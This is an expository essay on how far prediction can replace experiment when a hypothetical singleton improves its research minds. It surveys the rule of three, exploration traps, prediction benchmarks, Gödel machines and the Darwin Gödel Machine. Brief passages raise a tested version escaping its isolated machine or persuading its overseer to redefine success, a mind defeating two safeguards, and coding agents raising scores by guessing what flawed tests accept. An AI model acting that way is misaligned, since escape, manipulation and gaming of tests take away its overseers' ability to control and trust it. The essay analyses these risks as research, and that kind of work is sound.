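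Changing many things at once can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose the engineers want to know how 16 traits of the research minds, such as persistence, caution and willingness to share results, affect one another. If they vary one trait at a time, they may need 15 experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N traits if the engineers can randomize any number of traits independently in the same experiment. That is five experiments for 16 traits, and 11 instead of 1,023 for 1,024 traits.

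In the worst case, no smaller number is enough. The result also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, biased selection of cases or feedback loops, but a society of minds that react to each other would surely contain feedback. Each experiment needs enough runs to average out luck, so five experiments may still mean thousands of trials.

### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Rare failures are much harder to measure than ordinary differences in performance. Suppose a version has a probability p of causing a disaster in each trial. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean trials the planner can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons, some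 of whom had been claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from new operations. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above about 3% at this level of confidence.

To show that a version causes a disaster in fewer than one trial in a million, the planner needs about three million trials without a disaster. If one trial ends in disaster, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. A singleton could complete three million trials by running a million copies for three months, but this works only if the copies fail independently and a disaster in a trial does no lasting harm outside it.

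Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of trials needed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a version of the rule in which the planner starts with knowledge equivalent to b earlier trials, and the bound becomes 3/(n + b). A planner willing to run only one million trials would need prior knowledge equivalent to another two million.

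With so little data, the choice of prior can dominate the result, so whoever chooses it has considerable influence over whether a version passes a safety trial. In one example from Winkler and colleagues, doctors know that an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. They give a new agent to 167 patients, and nobody reacts. The simple rule puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, which is 12 times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues then assume that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and almost certainly less than five times as risky. The upper bound falls to 0.11%, although by their measure this assumption is equivalent to data from only 28 patients. Common priors meant to express ignorance give bounds from almost zero to 1.8%.

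The engineers may need fewer tests if they use the structure of the system. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail in the same trial. About 3,000 tests of each without a failure would put their failure rates below one in a thousand, and if they fail independently, the chance of both failing is below one in a million. This takes 6,000 tests instead of three million. But this reduction depends entirely on independence, which 6,000 tests can't confirm precisely enough, and a research mind clever enough to defeat one safeguard might also defeat the other.

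Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious-looking bound can make a planner less careful. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others of certain genetic disorders. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 4,300 on the false-alarm rate, and with that figure the chance that she had the disorder was less than 2%. A more realistic estimate, based on expert advice, gave about 5%. Similarly, if an alarm for dangerous minds has never gone off by mistake, a planner that uses the upper bound as its false-alarm rate could be too quick to ignore a real warning.

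### Exploration and traps

In most of these results, a bad trial wastes one month's work and the planner can try again, but some mistakes may be irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an agent that has to explore a world that may contain traps.

The agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its value is the average reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between its value and the best value possible from its current situation shrinks toward zero. This standard is modest. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically, because nothing better is possible from there.

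The theorem needs one assumption about the actual world, that the agent's value doesn't approach the maximum, so there is always some conceivable improvement. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Given this, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either bring the event about or reach a point after which it no longer has recurring chances to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

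The proof has two steps. First, suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. After the last try, its experience is still compatible with a world in which one more would bring maximum reward forever. The agent would fall short of the best value in that world, so it can't be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely many times. Second, if the agent keeps getting opportunities to try something that has at least a fixed chance of destroying it each time, that course of action will eventually destroy it. If the chance is one in a thousand per try, the agent has a 37% probability of surviving 1,000 tries and a less than 0.005% probability of surviving 10,000.

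A singleton that insisted on eventually finding the best possible civilization, whatever the world turned out to be like, would be in the same position. Settling for slightly less than the best wouldn't help if it still wanted its guarantee to cover every possible world. Suppose it scores 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1 and would accept any score within 0.05 of the best achievable. An untried course of action might still lead to a score of 1, which is 0.4 better, so the first step of the proof works as before. The tolerance would help only if the singleton already scored at least 0.95, because then no discovery could improve its score by more than 0.05.

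To escape, the singleton has to treat some possibilities as too unlikely to be worth checking. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that does this. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that this step will never come. Testing the second action once at the start is worthwhile, because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to nearly 0.59. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is less than 1%. Another test would reduce the agent's expected value to below 0.46, so it stops exploring. It might never find the better option, which seems acceptable in exchange for avoiding traps. How safe the policy is depends on the agent's starting beliefs, since an agent that thinks a trap is probably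 rewarding will walk into it.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more often it asks the mentor to act. The rest of the time, it does whatever it currently believes is best. They prove that the probability of asking falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a small grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

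Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and that Mentee can still fall into a trap while doing what it wrongly thinks is best. The singleton could mentor its research minds, but it has no such mentor itself, because nobody has already explored the future. The nearest substitute is its existing practice, which has not yet led to disaster. Using that practice as the mentor would guarantee only that, in the long run, the civilization does no worse than it would by carrying on as before.

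Cohen and colleagues also compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from mistakes, which might break an arm but not a neck. A singleton can do this for digital minds better than any parent, by keeping a backup and running each risky version on an isolated machine. If the version destroys itself, the singleton restores the old one, having learned something and lost little. Backups don't help if a version escapes from the machine or persuades the singleton to change what counts as success.

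## Tests of how well prediction replaces experiment

Researchers can measure how reliable predictions are by hiding the results of some experiments, asking a person or a machine to predict them, and comparing the answers with what happened. Years before AI systems could take such tests, people were arguing about how much thought alone could achieve.

### Falling apples and thinkism

In *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tells a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern that looks like a binary message. It delivers about 4.2 million bits in a month and a half, then stops for ten years. Scientists arrange the bits in a grid and eventually infer that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. After several more grids, they understand most of the senders' physics, and they eventually build machines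 in the senders' world before the senders notice.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Each new bit can also be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but that still allows very fast learning. A theory that starts with odds of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needs about 1,000 perfectly informative bits to become likely, and one webcam frame contains millions of bits.

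The writer Kevin Kelly takes nearly the opposite view in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thinking alone. He argues that no machine could discover how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations run faster, but someone has to check them against the real system, which runs at its own pace. Kelly still expects AI to speed up science considerably.

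The two positions are closer than they sound. In Yudkowsky's story, two theories survive the years of thought that follow the first grid. One treats the grid as a cellular automaton and fails when the second grid arrives. The other needs a major revision after the third. So even this brilliant civilization needs new data to choose between its theories, though very little. Kelly doesn't estimate how much data any discovery requires.

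The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, took the apple example literally and asked what a superintelligence could learn from a few frames of video. The first frames could teach it a lot. If the apple turns slightly between frames, the shift in its markings suggests a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame makes acceleration visible. After that, each frame adds less because it mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed. A better camera may not help either, since in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records no more about the world than a toy one.

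Gravity is especially hard to infer from video because, although all masses attract each other under Newton's law, two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The figure in titotal's post is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. From the video alone, the simplest conclusion is that apples don't attract each other and something else makes them fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To detect the attraction between objects in a room, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's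 theory came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from photographs of starlight during an eclipse.

This reply refutes the claim that a superintelligence would find these theories probable after three frames. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker. He says only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration. That may well be true, but it helps a planner little. The engineers could list both "B is better than A" and "A is better than B" as hypotheses and still have to find out which is right. Cavendish's apparatus also shows why watching more of the world is often a poor substitute for experiment. He removed the wind, which no amount of video of falling apples would have done.

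### When the laws are already known

A singleton would have every physics textbook and centuries of measurements, so it wouldn't have to work out the laws of physics from scratch. But knowing the laws doesn't always let you calculate what follows from them. The Schrödinger equation governs the electrons in any battery material, and an exact solution has to cover every combination of positions those electrons could occupy. On a grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers and describing two takes a million. Describing the 28 electrons of one sodium atom and one chlorine atom takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

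Physicists therefore use approximations. They often want to calculate a material's band gap, a range of energies its electrons can't have, which determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell absorbs. A fast method treats the electrons as if they formed a uniform gas. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and it often gives half the true gap or less. A much better method, called GW, has a running time that grows with the fourth power. If the faster method takes a minute for 100 electrons and the methods differ only in how they scale, GW takes 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, the faster method takes about 17 hours and GW almost two years. Even a thorough version of GW misses the band gap by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

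An engineer who needs the band gap of a new material to within 1% will usually have to make the material and measure it. Approximate calculations are still useful for deciding what to test, where an error of 10% does little harm. A materials scientist may use a quick calculation to discard 90% of several thousand candidates, use a more accurate one to discard most of the rest, then make only the last few.

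A trained neural network might find a shortcut that physicists have missed. Wolfram tested this on a cellular automaton, using a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters. He trained it on 32 million examples of patterns 64 cells wide to continue each pattern from its first half. On new patterns, the network predicted simple behaviour correctly but complicated behaviour only roughly. More training helped, but the improvement seemed to be levelling off. He trained a second network on solutions to the three-body problem, the problem of predicting how three masses move under their mutual gravity. It predicted simple paths fairly well but did progressively worse on more complicated ones.

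Wolfram reads the second failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. This evidence is weak, because a larger or differently built network might find a shortcut that this one missed, and he presents the results as pictures rather than error rates. The first experiment does show that predicting a system's behavior can take more computation than running it. Running the automaton for another 64 steps takes about 4,000 cell updates, while the network has to use each of its 800,000 numbers at least once. Similarly, a planner that uses a huge model to predict how a small mind will do in a short test may use more computation than the test itself.

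The assumptions built into a network also affect its predictions, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolfram trained small networks on the start of a smooth wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring. The networks reproduced the part they were trained on but couldn't continue it. Changing the formula that each unit applies to its input changed the prediction, even with the same training data.

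Protein folding is the best-known success of this kind of prediction. Physicists never had a practical way to calculate from basic laws how a protein folds, but neural networks now predict the shapes of many proteins well. In Wolfram's examples, the predictions match experiments closely for simple structures and often less well for complicated ones. This result supports both sides of the 2008 argument. Kelly ridiculed a scenario in which a superintelligence solved protein folding in a few hours, and he underestimated how much of that problem computers could solve. But the networks learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

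### Ranking hidden experiments

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test of current systems in *Science Prediction Universe*. They collected 100 ranking tasks from 85 recent papers in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and made 16 more from unpublished laboratory experiments. Each task describes a set of experiments, and an AI agent has to rank them by their measured results. In one task, the agent has to predict which of 13 versions of a chemical reaction, using different bases, gives the highest yield. The agent has up to eight hours and a computer with a powerful graphics chip. It may search the web and run simulations, but not look up the study's results.

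The score is the rank correlation between the agent's order and the measured order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Tu and colleagues tested twelve models in thirteen configurations. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the published tasks, 0.478, but safety filters stopped it on more than half of them. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431 at its medium setting. The lowest average was 0.227. In a typical run, an agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, while guessing would average 50%.

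If a planner's forecasts about minds were right 64% of the time, a forecast that version B is better would give odds of about 1.8:1 that it is. In the earlier example, where B succeeds 60% of the time and A 50%, a planner starting from even odds needed about 230 trials to be confident. Starting from odds of 1.8:1 would reduce that by only about 30 trials.

The choice of tasks affects these scores. The experts who built the benchmark avoided experiments whose results simply rise or fall with one quantity, such as a concentration, because an agent could score well by extending the trend. They also avoided results too close together to rank reliably. Most of the published tasks had to be suitably difficult, which the experts judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's performance in pilot runs. The average over all the experiments that scientists perform might be quite different. The unpublished tasks are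 a useful check because model scores played no part in choosing them, and nobody could have found the answers online. Agents that completed at least nine of these averaged between 0.206 and 0.405, so the modest scores are probably not just a result of choosing tasks that one model did badly on.

Reliability depended much more on what the agents had to predict than on which agent predicted it. In one pair of unpublished tasks, the experimenters dissolved the same lithium salt in various solvents. When the agents ranked the solutions by how well they conduct ions, all thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked them by the range of voltages each solution can withstand, no configuration scored above 0.07 and one scored −0.55. A chemist could reasonably skip most of the conductivity measurements but would do better to ignore the agents' voltage rankings. Both properties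 matter for a battery, and an agent's success in predicting conductivity did not show that it could predict voltage range.

Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum effort on the same tasks and found no detectable difference in performance. The maximum setting typically took almost five times as long and scored slightly lower, and the statistics rule out all but a very small improvement. This is about as close as anyone has come to a direct test of thinkism, because only the amount of thinking changed, not the model or the information available to it. The result supports Kelly's view on this narrow point. It doesn't show that a more capable mind would do no better, and some models did score much higher than others. The six leading configurations averaged 0.39 or more, while the other seven averaged less than 0.32.

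When agents went wrong, they had usually chosen the wrong thing to calculate. Many correctly simulated a property that was easy to compute but had little effect on the measured result. Others started with a good ranking but made it worse by revising it based on an unchecked assumption. The agents also relied on the same rules of thumb, in which a result steadily rises or falls with some property of the material. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.52 on average, but with the measurements at only 0.33. Agreement among a dozen models would therefore be weaker evidence for a ranking than a planner might expect.

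### Fewer trials or none

A predictor can be too unreliable to replace a trial and still save most of the trials. Suppose the singleton's engineers have 1,000 ideas for improving their research minds, and 10% would work. They have a predictor with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it accepts 80% of the ideas that would work, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it rejects 80% of those that would fail:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
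|---|---|---|---|
| Would work | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Would fail | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the accepted ideas work, so the engineers need about 3.3 trials per success instead of 10, assuming one trial is enough to show whether an idea works. The predictor therefore cuts the number of trials by about two thirds, even though it is wrong about most of the ideas it accepts.

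This predictor can reduce the number of trials per success by at most a factor of four, however rare good ideas are. It is four times as likely to accept an idea that would work as one that would fail, so acceptance multiplies the odds of success by four. If only 1% of ideas work, the engineers need about 26 trials per success instead of 100.

Skipping the trials requires a far better predictor. For 95% of the ideas the engineers adopt untested to work, the predictor can accept only about 4 of the 900 bad ideas, instead of 180. Its specificity has to rise from 80% to over 99.5%. Even then, one in twenty adopted changes would fail, which might be tolerable for changes to how laboratory notes are sorted but not for changes to the minds' values.

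The correlations that Tu and colleagues measured can be put in roughly the same terms. If predictions and results both follow bell curves and have a rank correlation of 0.48, about 32% of the candidates in the top tenth of the predictions are also in the top tenth of the results. A scientist looking for top-tenth candidates would need about three trials to find each one, instead of ten. With a correlation of 0.23, the lowest average in the test, the scientist would need about five. By this estimate, the best current systems are about as useful for screening as the engineers' imaginary predictor, but far from good enough to replace trials.

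Predictions are also cheap. A run in this test cost between $0.22 and $66 on average, depending on the model. If making and testing a new material costs thousands of dollars, even the weakest predictor would save more than it cost.

Combining predictors helps if their errors are independent. If the engineers tested only the ideas that two such predictors both accepted, they would expect to test 64 good ideas and 36 bad ones, a success rate of 64%. But if both predictors relied on the same rules of thumb, as the AI agents seemed to, the second would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

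Screening also means that the engineers never test the 20 good ideas that the predictor rejects. These may be the most original ones, since a predictor trained on past successes is likely to reject ideas that don't resemble them. Finding all 20 would take 740 trials, or 37 per success. The engineers could instead test 100 of the rejected ideas at random. They would expect only two or three to work, but they could then estimate how many good ideas they are missing. If they ran no such trials, the predictor could get worse for years without anyone noticing.

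### Knowing which predictions to trust

A planner could safely skip some trials if it knew which of its predictions were reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology to 15 language models and to human experts who hadn't helped write the questions. Some questions were multiple choice, while others asked for a number or a written explanation. All came from studies published after March 2025, so that the models couldn't have seen the results in training.

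The experts answered about 20% of the questions correctly, and the models between 14% and 26%. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since overtaken these and might score higher. The results aren't comparable with those of Tu and colleagues, because predicting an outcome is harder than ranking candidates. An expert who can't say how much a drug will shrink a tumour may still know which of two drugs will shrink it more.

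Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and the models to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts correctly predicted about 5% of the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings to decide which experiments to skip, but the models' ratings would be almost useless for this.

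This makes the experts' foresight much more useful than their 20% average suggests, but only for a limited share of questions. If they were right at least 5% of the time on the other questions, the 80% group could have included no more than about a fifth of their answers, because a larger share would have raised their average above 20%. Even in that group, one answer in five was wrong. The results support using prediction for the minority of questions where scientists have good reason for confidence and running experiments for the rest.

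The models also had trouble deciding which facts mattered. Their accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average when experts supplied relevant background from earlier studies, but it often fell when the models wrote their own background notes, because these introduced irrelevant details and false assumptions. Adding the models' notes to the experts' usually lowered accuracy too. This resembles the later finding that agents often simulate the wrong property. In both tests, much of the difficulty was recognizing what the result depends on, which people often learn by doing experiments.

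### Choosing which experiment to run

Foresight can also help a researcher choose a better next experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill in AI research, which is probably closer than battery chemistry to improving digital minds. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and carries out each experiment. This separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing at most on one advanced chip.

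Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions to provide a baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task and compared how much computing the person and the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would take about 17 hours of experiments to match what an expert achieved in 40.

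AI judgement did better in this test than in either of the others, perhaps because the model could use the result of each guess to choose the next experiment. A scientist working this way needs to guess only well enough to choose an informative experiment, without predicting the final outcome, and a wrong guess loses a few hours. The measured efficiency therefore combines foresight with skill at learning from trials, and the test doesn't show how much each contributes.

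The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have shown no such acceleration. If the faster trend continued until a model was 100 times as efficient as an expert, the model could match 40 hours of the expert's experiments in 24 minutes. Premise 4 would still be true, since the planner would have to try variants, but this would be little burden for a planner with plenty of computing power.

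Better judgement would help mainly with questions that experiments can answer quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast feedback and clear scores. If the singleton wants to know whether a society of a million copies of B will still have the same values in fifty years, better judgement might reduce the number of trials from ten to one. But that trial would still take fifty years, unless the singleton could speed up both the minds and everything that influences them.

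## How AI developers and laboratories test what they cannot predict

A program that can rewrite its own code needs a way to decide which rewrites to keep. It could try to prove beforehand that a rewrite will help, which would be pure design, or it could make the rewrite and test the result. Computer scientists have worked out both methods in some detail. In practice, AI developers rely on the second, and the main resource it requires is computing power.

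### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making. One part of the program interacts with the environment, using any method its programmer chooses. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what the program's initial code was, how the environment may respond to the program's outputs, and how much each event raises or lowers the program's reward.

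The program searches until it finds a rewrite of its code and a proof that making the rewrite now leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is means continuing the search, which might find something better later, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. The program then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't make a change that is only locally best, provided its axioms are consistent.

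The proof only has to show which choice brings more reward, not how much either brings. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes, whatever the total reward turns out to be. Engineers choosing between versions A and B of a research mind need only the same kind of comparison.

Finding the first proof could take a very long time. The initial searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. If the right program is 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, the search may take roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times as long as running that program alone. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second could need 40,000 years to finish the program's first step. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher has proved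 that this would help.

The axioms are a more serious problem. Suppose the singleton's engineers give such a machine the axiom that any battery material that survives a week of testing will last ten years. The machine might then prove that version B, which tests each material for a week, is better than version A, which tests for a year. If the axiom is false, B will recommend batteries that fail in their third year, even though the proof was valid. The engineers could use a weaker axiom that is more likely to be true, but the machine could then prove fewer rewrites to be improvements.

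Better mathematicians wouldn't remove this problem, because nobody has a list of true axioms from which to prove that one research mind will find more battery materials than another. In mathematics, people know which axioms they are using, and AI systems already write proofs in bulk. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.

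Schmidhuber's machine acts only on proofs, but it can still learn from observation. One of its instructions turns the current contents of a readable part of memory into a theorem, so the machine could run a trial and reason from the result. Schmidhuber justifies this instruction partly by noting that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out its output.

### What a self-improving program cannot prove

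Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine can't adopt a useful rewrite unless its axioms imply that the rewrite is useful. With limited power, it also can't adopt rewrites whose proofs are too long to find. Engineers who can't prove that a change helps can still try it on a few hundred problems and count the successes. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument that these limits shouldn't worry anyone because humans can't do much either where no proof exists.

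A different problem arises when the new program will make its own decisions by proof. Suppose version A takes only actions it can prove safe and is deciding whether to build version B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can't check in advance every action B will ever take, so it has to prove that any action B proves safe is in fact safe. Because A and B share axioms, A would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

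Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's result, rules this out. It implies that a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If A could prove its assurance for every action, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including cutting the cooling to its own data centre.

Logicians have looked for ways round this obstacle. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) tried an axiom that lets an agent trust its future versions if they use the same proof system. They give a simple example in which this axiom is too powerful and justifies terrible decisions, even though it looks reasonable. A could instead give B weaker axioms that A can prove sound, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify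 their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions that allow an endless line of agents without their deductive power ever falling below a chosen level. Each agent has a provable justification for activating the next.

The obstacle may matter little to a planner that accepts high probability in place of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents would have no reason to alter their own decision-making, assuming that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. One proof also requires the agent to assume that its own decisions are good, which they admit is a bold and unjustifiable assumption.

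Demski and colleagues want such results to respect what earlier researchers called the Vingean principle, that an agent may have to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict. The singleton would be in this position if it replaced its engineers with cleverer ones. It couldn't predict their designs, or it wouldn't need them, but it might still be able to predict some of their general properties, and so have good reasons to expect them to follow their instructions.

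Rice's theorem is the third result that people cite against proving things about programs, and they often overstate it. Suppose the engineers want a checker that reads any program and correctly determines whether it will ever find a usable battery material. Someone can defeat the checker by writing a program R that first runs the checker on R's own code. If the answer is yes, R does nothing. If the answer is no, R behaves like version A and finds a material, so the checker is wrong in both cases. The same construction works for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

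The theorem therefore shows that every general checker fails on at least one program. It doesn't show that checkers fail on most programs, or that running a program is the only way to learn what it does. R contains a copy of the checker in order to contradict it, and no engineer would propose such a program as a research mind. The engineers could also let their checker return "don't know" and reject any mind that gets this result. To find out whether B will print a certain result within a billion steps, they can run it for a billion steps. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem covers functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine encounters only finitely many events in its lifetime.

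The engineers can still prove useful facts about a mind's code, such as that it never uses more than a fixed amount of memory. But these theorems rule out a planner that uses proof alone to adopt every change that would help and no others.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They considered proof impractical because whether an apparently useful new tool helps a program that writes software depends on how the underlying language model was trained and on what else the program contains. A tool that works well in one setup may cause the model to make errors in another.

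Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the surrounding code that lets it read, write and run software. The language model itself stays fixed, and only the surrounding code changes. Since changing that code is a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had just two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times for each benchmark:

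1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the best children go on to another 140.
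5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

The rule for picking parents gives each agent a weight. If an agent has solved a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent with a score of 50% and no children has a weight of 0.5, while one with 20% and no children has 0.047, so the system is about ten times as likely to pick the first. Once the first has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045 and the system is almost equally likely to pick either. The search therefore gradually moves away from a successful agent towards ones it has hardly explored.

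The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source software. The best agent's score on it rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three simpler methods:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
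| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. This comparison exaggerates the value of variety, because a system that keeps only its latest agent can't go back after a bad change. A version that always modifies the best agent avoids that problem, and the full method beat that version by about ten points on one benchmark and eight on the other, probably because some useful changes lower an agent's score at first. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored below their own parents. But Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%, so it is hard to say how much of either gap was due to chance.

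They compare the process to Darwinian evolution. Whether the archive is a Darwinian population is a separate question, but the changes are nothing like random mutations, because a language model diagnoses each failure and proposes a remedy. That takes a good deal of foresight, though evidently not enough to avoid breaking the program, since only 51% of the children in the full method could still edit code. If the model can't reliably predict whether a change will break the program, developers still have to test whether the change improves it.

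The changes that survived were sensible and rather ordinary. The best agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task before another model chose the best. Human engineers had already reached about the same level by design. The best independently checked open-source agent, built on the same language model, scored 51% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, the search produced agents that far surpassed Aider, a popular agent that people had developed and tested for over a year, so both approaches there relied on testing.

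### How trials mislead

One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so working child agents accounts for roughly $14,000. Most of the money probably went on testing ideas, with much less spent on generating them.

Even so, the tests were small. By Lehr's rule, if two agents each attempt a different set of 60 tasks, their success rates must differ by about 25 percentage points for the tests to detect the difference reliably. Giving both agents the same tasks helps. Because the scores are noisy, the top agent in the archive probably ranks first partly by luck. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38% on the 50 tasks that the system had used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent's score hardly changed, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5.

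The gains also depended on the language model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents from the SWE-bench run, the first agent scored 19% and the best one 59.5%. When they put the same model into the agents from the Polyglot run, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the second gain is only 1.2 points. Likewise, a planner that tested version B with one kind of memory and then gave all the copies another kind could keep nearly all of the improvement or hardly any.

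The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, was meant to be the reliable version because people had filtered out the unsolvable problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59% of the 138 often-failed problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed.

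These faults alone don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, since the first and last agents used the same language model on the same benchmark. But if a test rejects correct solutions, an agent can raise its score by guessing what the test accepts, and part of the improvement might have come from this. Thousands of developers had used the benchmark by then, so a singleton shouldn't assume that it would quickly notice a fault in its own tests.

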